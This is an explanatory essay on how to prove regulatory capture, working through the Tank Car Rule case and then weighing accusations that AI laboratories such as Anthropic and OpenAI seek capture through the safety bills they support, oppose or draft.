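Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process, or its result, in which an industry by its own intent and action repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

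- State an account of the public interest that other people could show to be wrong.
- Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry acted with the intention of producing the shift, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Most allegations of capture lack the third requirement, proof of the industry's action and intent. Writers often point to the industry's motive instead, but an industry nearly always has one. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) comes closer than any other American case to meeting all three requirements, but even there they find proof of action and intent elusive.

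The first requirement is the most open to dispute. Engstrom points out that every capture claim depends on a guess about what regulation would have looked like without the industry's influence, and that people can defend virtually any policy as serving the public. Wallach also notes that the definition refers to "the" public interest, as though there were only one. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether to measure the public interest by the repeated choices of democratic majorities or by economic costs and benefits. They ask only that scholars commit to some account and defend it.

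That does not fully solve the problem, but it helps. Democracy Journal's *Getting Regulation Right* (2015) quotes Wallach's complaint that people who allege capture avoid having to show why a policy is bad, and under the first requirement they would have to show it. Croley adds that interest-group theorists cannot fairly object to a loose idea of the public interest, since they rely on one whenever they condemn favours to industry.

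The third requirement is hardest to meet when an industry wins by persuasion. James Kwak, a law professor, uses the term "cultural capture" for cases in which regulators absorb an industry's worldview and sincerely believe they are serving the public. Engstrom objects that this looks much like the ordinary competition of ideas. Carpenter and Moss would count it as capture only if the firms set out to change how regulators think and the public lost as a result.

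### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

A captured rule may still do more good than harm, so proving capture does not settle what to do about it. Moss and Carpenter express this in algebra, where B is a rule's benefits, K its costs and C the loss that capture causes. If any net gain is enough to justify a rule, capture is weak when C is smaller than B − K and strong when C is larger.

Suppose a safety rule would bring $100 million in benefits and cost $60 million, for a net gain of $40 million. If the industry obtains exemptions that reduce the benefits by $15 million, the public still gains $25 million, and capture is weak. If the exemptions reduce the benefits by $50 million, the public loses $10 million and would be better off without the rule, so capture is strong. Even slight industry influence can produce strong capture if the rule's net gain is small. A $6 million concession is enough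 when the net gain is $5 million.

The distinction matters most to people who call for deregulation as soon as they find capture. Only strong capture could justify abolishing a rule, and Moss and Carpenter suspect that it is rare. Engstrom also advises scepticism towards reforms that assume it. But C is the difference between the actual rule and the one officials would have written without the industry's influence. Nobody can observe that hypothetical rule, so the question is still hard to answer even though the algebra makes it clear.

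Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when firms get regulation weakened to save money rather than using it against rivals. They give a possible example from the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Deregulation is a poor remedy for strong corrosive capture because it would give the firms more of what they wanted. Replacing the agency or rewriting its rules may work better.

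### Why a benefit to incumbents is not proof

Stigler advised scholars to deduce a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some. They criticise the economist Kip Viscusi on these grounds. Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped seeking changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they complied with it, and presumed that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. But rules also last because American institutions make change difficult, or because the public supports them.

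Carpenter made the objection precise in *Protection without Capture* (2004), a mathematical model of a regulator that must decide whether to approve new products, such as drugs, and learns about their quality as evidence comes in. In the model, the regulator responds to political pressure but no firm has captured it, and established firms can still have an advantage.

A simplified example shows one way a regulator can approve an established firm's drug sooner than a newcomer's while holding both to the same safety standard. Suppose the regulator approves a drug once it is 95% sure the drug is safe, which means odds of 19 to 1. Each successful trial doubles the odds. An established firm with a good record starts at 4 to 1, and three trials take it to 8, 16 and then 32 to 1. A newcomer starts at 1 to 1 and needs five trials. If each trial takes a year, the established firm gets to market two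 years earlier.

Someone who looked only at approval times would conclude that the regulator was protecting incumbents. A researcher could test whether learning or capture explains the faster approvals by comparing firms with equally good records. The gap in approval times should close if learning explains it, but under capture it should remain wherever one firm has more political influence. The model shows only that faster approval for large firms is weak evidence of capture, not that any real agency is free of it.

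Carpenter's *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) lists reasons other than capture why decisions may match an industry's wishes. Officials may be representing a legitimate interest, for example, or the industry and the public may want the same thing. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found an example of such shared interests in the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to widen the broadcast band. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision. Moss and Decker found essentially no evidence that existing stations had quietly influenced the commission, though later writers attributed the refusal to such influence.

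Capture and a rival explanation occasionally predict opposite results. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes such a case from the economist Clare Leaver's work on the state commissions that regulate utilities. If commissioners go easy on utilities because they have grown close to them, formal reviews of utility rates should be rarer under longer terms of office, but if they fear noisy complaints that would damage their reputations, reviews should be rarer under shorter terms. Between 1982 and 1990, the share of utilities facing a review fell from about 64% to 5% in states that shortened terms, and from about 57% to 25% in states that kept long ones. Leaver estimated that the fall was about 26 percentage points larger in the states that shortened terms, as fear of complaints predicts.

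A utility's loud complaints about its regulator are evidence against a cosy relationship, but not against every kind of capture. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers industries that get their way by threats, so a utility that complained to frighten commissioners might still fit it.

### The Tank Car Rule

In 2013 a runaway oil train derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Two years later the US Department of Transportation issued new safety requirements for trains that carry large amounts of flammable liquid. The department's Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) led work on the rule, *Hazardous Materials* (2015), which covered tank car design, speed limits, brakes and routes.

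*Failure to Capture* (Scheffler 2020) is a detailed study of how the department wrote this rule. Scheffler wanted to know how far businesses get the outcomes they want, because he found that earlier research gave little guidance on the size of their influence. For instance, Jason and Susan Yackee examined 30 rules and nearly 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001. The Center for American Progress reports that business interests sent more than 57% of the comments and influenced the final rules, while other commenters did not. But if an industry's comments reduce what a rule would cost it from $100 million to $90 million, the industry has influenced the rule without getting most of what it wanted.

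Scheffler found several limits on what businesses could achieve in the Tank Car Rule, and concluded that they do not routinely exert anything close to systematic control over federal rulemaking. Public records support him on this rule. The companies disagreed among themselves. According to Railway Age's *Tank car builders don't agree on DOT-111 obsolescence timeline*, the manufacturer Greenbrier urged the White House to disregard Greenbrier's own trade association and keep to the department's schedule for renewing the fleet. After the final rule appeared, ISHN's *Few pleased by new DOT rule on tank cars carrying hazmat* reported disappointment among both railroads and safety advocates. PHMSA (2015) considered five appeals, four from trade groups for railroads, chemical makers, fuel refiners and shippers of dangerous goods, and one filed jointly by two groups of Native American tribes.

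The evidence is mixed. Greenbrier builds tank cars, so a faster schedule would have brought it orders, and a follower of Stigler could say that one part of the industry had prevailed over another. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, objected that the final rule appeared to replace an emergency order that required railroads to notify states about oil trains. The department itself had found that the railroads had not shown that this information was confidential.

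The companies also prevailed later on one of the rule's requirements, that some trains have electronically controlled brakes. Many in the industry opposed it, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. In December 2015 Congress ordered the department to test the brakes again and redo the economic analysis. The Federal Railroad Administration repealed the requirement in September 2018 (Earthjustice 2018), which an observer who stopped in 2015 would have missed.

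The repeal looks like corrosive capture, but under Carpenter and Moss's requirements an accuser would still have more to prove. Policy did move towards the industry, but whether it moved away from the public interest depends on whether the brakes were worth their cost. The SMART Union, which represents rail workers, relayed an Associated Press finding that the department's analysis had left out up to $117 million in avoided damage. That omission is serious, but the accuser would have to show that it was large enough to change the result. They would also have to show that pressure from the railroads caused the repeal. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation that elected politicians have approved is less likely to be capture than deregulation that an agency begins by itself, and here Congress had ordered the review.

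Experts disagreed even about the value of the rule as a whole. The Mercatus Center's *Hazardous Materials*, a comment on the 2014 proposal, objected that the proposal's economic case assumed ten US accidents in 20 years that each did more than $1 billion of damage, when none had ever occurred. Resources for the Future's *PHMSA's 2015 Tank Car Rule* calculated that repealing the rule would impose very large net costs on society. The two differ mainly over how to count rare disasters, and this can affect whether a concession to the railroads looks like capture or sensible policy.

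A study of one rule cannot show how often businesses control rulemaking, and Posner's complaint about selected cases also applies to critics of capture theory. Walters (2019) avoided this problem by tracing every petition for a new or changed rule that three agencies received between 2000 and 2016. Businesses may have petitioned more often than individuals and public interest groups, but Walters found little evidence of full capture. But both studies concern formal rulemaking, where Engstrom would least expect capture.

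### How much proof to demand

Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real capture, since firms seldom record an intention to harm the public. They accept this risk because they think over-diagnosis is far more common.

Shapiro would presume capture when an agency consistently adopts the industry's proposals, and let the agency or the industry rebut the presumption by showing that the choices were the best available under the law. He argues that most regulatory statutes tell agencies to protect the public as far as is reasonable given the cost, while firms generally want the least demanding rule they can get. An agency that consistently adopts their proposals is therefore probably not doing what Congress asked. Putting the burden of proof on the agency is also practical, because it knows why it made its decisions and outsiders often do not.

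Presuming capture leads to more false alarms. Suppose that 20 agencies out of 100 are captured. A presumption might flag 18 of them along with 24 of the other 80, so more than half of the 42 flagged agencies would have to explain themselves despite not being captured. A stricter standard might identify 5 captured agencies, miss 15 and wrongly flag none. Nobody knows the real figures. Carpenter's model and work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, suggest that the false alarms could be numerous. McCarty showed that where an industry is technically complex, even a public-spirited regulator must rely on firms for information, and that the resulting rules may favour the firms and still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

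The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in 2010, shows how much the burden of proof matters. Shapiro considers it a clear case of capture because the oil industry largely drove the agency's policy and the result was a disaster. Christopher Carrigan, whose study Moss and Carpenter describe, found that voters and elected legislators had also pushed the agency towards the industry and had given it the conflicting aims of promoting drilling and making drilling safe. Under Shapiro's presumption, the agency would have to offer this explanation in its defence, whereas Carpenter and Moss would require its accusers to rule it out.

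## Capture as an accusation, in rulemaking and in AI policy

Carpenter and Moss wanted scholars to prove capture before alleging it, but most people who use the word are fighting over a particular rule. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, the political scientist Yackee (2022) examined whether they use it differently depending on whether they win or lose. She gave interest groups involved in 41 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations and guidance documents the same definition of capture and asked whether industry had captured the process. Groups that had worked on the same rule still disagreed, and those that had achieved their goals were less likely to call the process captured.

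Yackee had predicted this from research on self-serving bias, the tendency to credit success to one's own merit and blame failure on other people. She also suggested that groups may use the charge strategically, to discredit a rule they dislike. Officials who reject a group's advice may therefore face accusations of capture no matter how they reached their decision.

Real capture could produce the same pattern, however. If the FDA let device manufacturers dictate a safety rule, patient groups would lose and rightly call the process captured, while the manufacturers would win and deny it. Bias would be the likelier explanation if manufacturers that lost also said that industry had captured the process, although a small manufacturer might mean that its larger rivals had done so. Perceptions like these don't measure how often capture happens, but they do show that an accusation is weak evidence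 on its own and that the winners' denials are no more trustworthy.

### Why a firm's support proves little

Many accusations of capture start from the fact that a large firm supports a rule. The accuser then makes two unreliable inferences, first that the rule must benefit the firm and then that it must harm the public.

A firm may support a rule that costs it money because it expects something worse otherwise. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that federal regulation is most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule. Managers may also believe that the rule is right. And a rule that benefits a firm can also benefit the public, as compulsory insurance might in the furniture-removal example.

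In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe laws that have both moral and commercial backers. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited because legal sellers were closed that day. Yandle argued that regulation lasts longest when it has both kinds of support, because the Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for what the bootleggers want.

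This helps explain why a law passes, but it does not settle whether the law is good. The merits of a Sunday ban depend on how much it reduces drinking, creates illegal trade and inconveniences people, whoever lobbied for it. The backers' motives are mainly a reason to read the details closely. Baptists and bootleggers would both want the shops shut on Sundays, but only the Baptists would want the police to pursue illegal sellers.

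### The charge against AI laboratories

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Licensing controls who may enter a market, and Stigler thought such control was one of the things industries want from the state. The next month the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI. His bootleggers were the executives who would profit if regulation kept out start-ups and freely available models. By the autumn Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was accusing the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

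The best-known version of the accusation came in October 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rebutted the charge (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

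By 2026 writers on the left and the right shared this suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the *New Republic*, Noah (2026) thought President Trump was foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, published in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, Doescher (2026) argued that Anthropic could not afford to lose the industry's effective oligopoly unless its revenue kept accelerating.

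In September 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post, the laboratories were discussing a joint slowdown in the development of the most advanced models. Sacks told them to slow down if they wished, but not to ask the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or to replace product liability with an approval process (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This charge is stronger than the one he made in 2025, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce are doing what a cartel does, even if they sincerely want to prevent a disaster. But a laboratory that slows down alone may lose business to its rivals, which is a reason for wanting an agreement.

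Amodei answered the general accusation in a 2026 exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. He objected to a "Silicon Valley shorthand where regulation = regulatory capture" and said the effect of regulation depends on its content. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He said Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies, including itself, and help smaller competitors. His examples were the size thresholds in two California bills and a plan to test the most advanced models more rigorously than others. Amodei has an obvious interest in this argument, but anyone can check it against the text of the proposals.

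### Fixed costs and size thresholds

The economic case for the accusation rests on compliance costs that do not grow with the size of the firm. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to hire an outside evaluator, secure its computers and publish safety reports, and that this costs each one $10 million a year. A laboratory with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%, which could easily exceed its profit. The laboratory might willingly accept the cost if the law drove such rivals out of the market.

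Suppose the law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million. The start-up pays nothing and the laboratory still pays $10 million, so the law slightly favours the start-up. But a company that has just passed the threshold pays 2% of its revenue, 40 times the laboratory's share. A threshold therefore protects small firms better than mid-sized challengers, which are probably the greater threat to a leading laboratory.

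Sacks made the fixed-cost argument against a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He objected to its threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his view that this is about a hundredth of what the leading models use, and that richer companies could absorb the costs more easily.

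The objection is strong if computing power is the only test. But under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework behind the draft, the rules would apply only if the developer also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up could pass 10²⁵ operations and still be exempt. Sacks's word "eventually" still matters, because successful start-ups grow and a fixed dollar threshold covers more companies every year. A law could address that by raising the threshold over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposing to base the rules on the size of the developer rather than on particular models.

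Accusers can also point to the government's dependence on the companies for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know far more than their regulators.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shares this distrust of a central AI regulator but argues that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" against competitors in recent decades. The paper also points to a danger missing from the usual accusation, which is that schools, doctors, lawyers and media companies all have reason to fear competition from AI, and any of them might try to use an AI regulator to protect themselves.

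### What the companies supported and opposed

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, although they should have welcomed it if they wanted strict regulation as a barrier to entry. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down. Anthropic asked for changes, including weaker enforcement before any harm had occurred, and got some of them. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it, and Amodei describes the company as having been "ambivalent". Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building its own large models, supported the bill, which Newsom vetoed.

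SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill. AINews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* lists two technology trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber for Progress, among the bill's opponents. Anthropic broke with other large companies again over a Massachusetts proposal that would make developers hire independent evaluators to assess their models every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

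The charge of using regulation to shut out rivals therefore fits Anthropic better than the industry as a whole. A company that already publishes safety reports gives up little by supporting a law that makes its competitors publish them too. But SB 53 would do little to shut out rivals, because the other large laboratories were already doing most of what it requires.

In Washington, much of the industry's effort went into stopping state laws. *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that technology companies and venture capitalists praised a White House proposal in March to bar states from enforcing AI safety restrictions. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation but by June thought his improvised crackdown on their industry was worse than anything President Biden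 had proposed. Their change of mind fits the Carnegie Endowment's point that firms often accept one rule because they fear another.

That same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft law that would regulate AI nationally and override some state laws (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. The sponsors introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

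### The bill Anthropic wrote

On October 16, 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Critics of capture theory seldom have such direct evidence of what a company asked for. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies, but Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

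The draft also made it hard for the government to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the department could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

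Details like this can distinguish a bootlegger from a Baptist, and critics could compare this one with Anthropic's own policy framework. The framework had called for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators, but the draft never allowed the Commerce Department to set any. The framework had also opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework itself. The draft would have overridden state laws on advanced AI without meeting that condition. Hashim thought, however, that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its treatment of company security, AI systems that escape their developers' control, and AI that automates AI research.

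Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a reply quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He said that the draft was discussion language for a few congressional offices, that its damage threshold came from California law, and that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. Mowshowitz replied that some AI disasters could not be undone, so the government needs to be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite part of the text. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said in December that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its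 task.

Safety advocates thought the draft too weak, while Sacks thought it covered too many companies. Both could be right. A law could impose paperwork on many firms yet rarely stop a dangerous model, which would suit an established laboratory very well. It is also possible that Anthropic was under pressure from a hostile administration and wrote the bill to protect itself from arbitrary orders, roughly as Hashim explains it. The two explanations imply different answers to whether Anthropic would accept a higher size threshold and stronger powers for the government. The company has promised changes, and its next draft will be better evidence than its statements about this one.

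### Stricter rules or looser ones?

Industry influences AI policy, and most of the evidence suggests that it pushes for looser rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about what capture might look like in the United States. The experts worried chiefly that it would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned direct advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These are perceptions, so Yackee's warning applies. An expert who wants stricter laws and has not got them may be quick to see capture.

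However, legislative outcomes and political spending have mostly favored lighter regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. In Europe, OpenAI publicly called for AI regulation while lobbying to keep its general-purpose models out of the "high risk" category in the EU's AI law. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. The industry is divided, since Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026, but the larger sum was for less regulation.

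Any capture here is therefore more likely to be the corrosive kind, in which firms weaken rules to save money, than the kind Sacks alleges. People who make his accusation often have interests of their own. Venture capitalists own shares in companies that safety laws might burden, and they can use the charge of capture to argue against those laws. Their interests don't make the charge false, just as Anthropic's interests don't make its proposals bad.

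### SB 53 and the burden of proof

Carpenter and Moss's test can be applied to SB 53. One account of the public interest that evidence could contradict is that the law should reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe enough to justify its cost, without keeping smaller developers out of the market.

To prove Sacks's charge, an accuser would have to show that SB 53 moved policy away from the public interest by protecting the leading laboratories. Anthropic publicly endorsed the bill, but it exempts small developers from its main duties, and groups representing large technology companies opposed it. The accuser would need evidence that start-ups gave up or sold themselves because of SB 53, and some sign that Anthropic intended this.

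The opposite charge, that the industry got California to settle for too little, has more support. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, so policy did move towards what the companies wanted, and their letters against the earlier bill show both action and intent. An accuser would still have to show that SB 1047 would have served the public better, which experts dispute, and that the companies' opposition helped cause the veto. Newsom gave a different reason for the veto, saying that the bill singled out models for their size and cost and ignored whether anyone was using them in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended the kind of transparency that SB 53 requires. Records of what the companies told his office before the veto, and of how his staff responded, would help show whether he would have signed SB 1047 without the companies'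 opposition.
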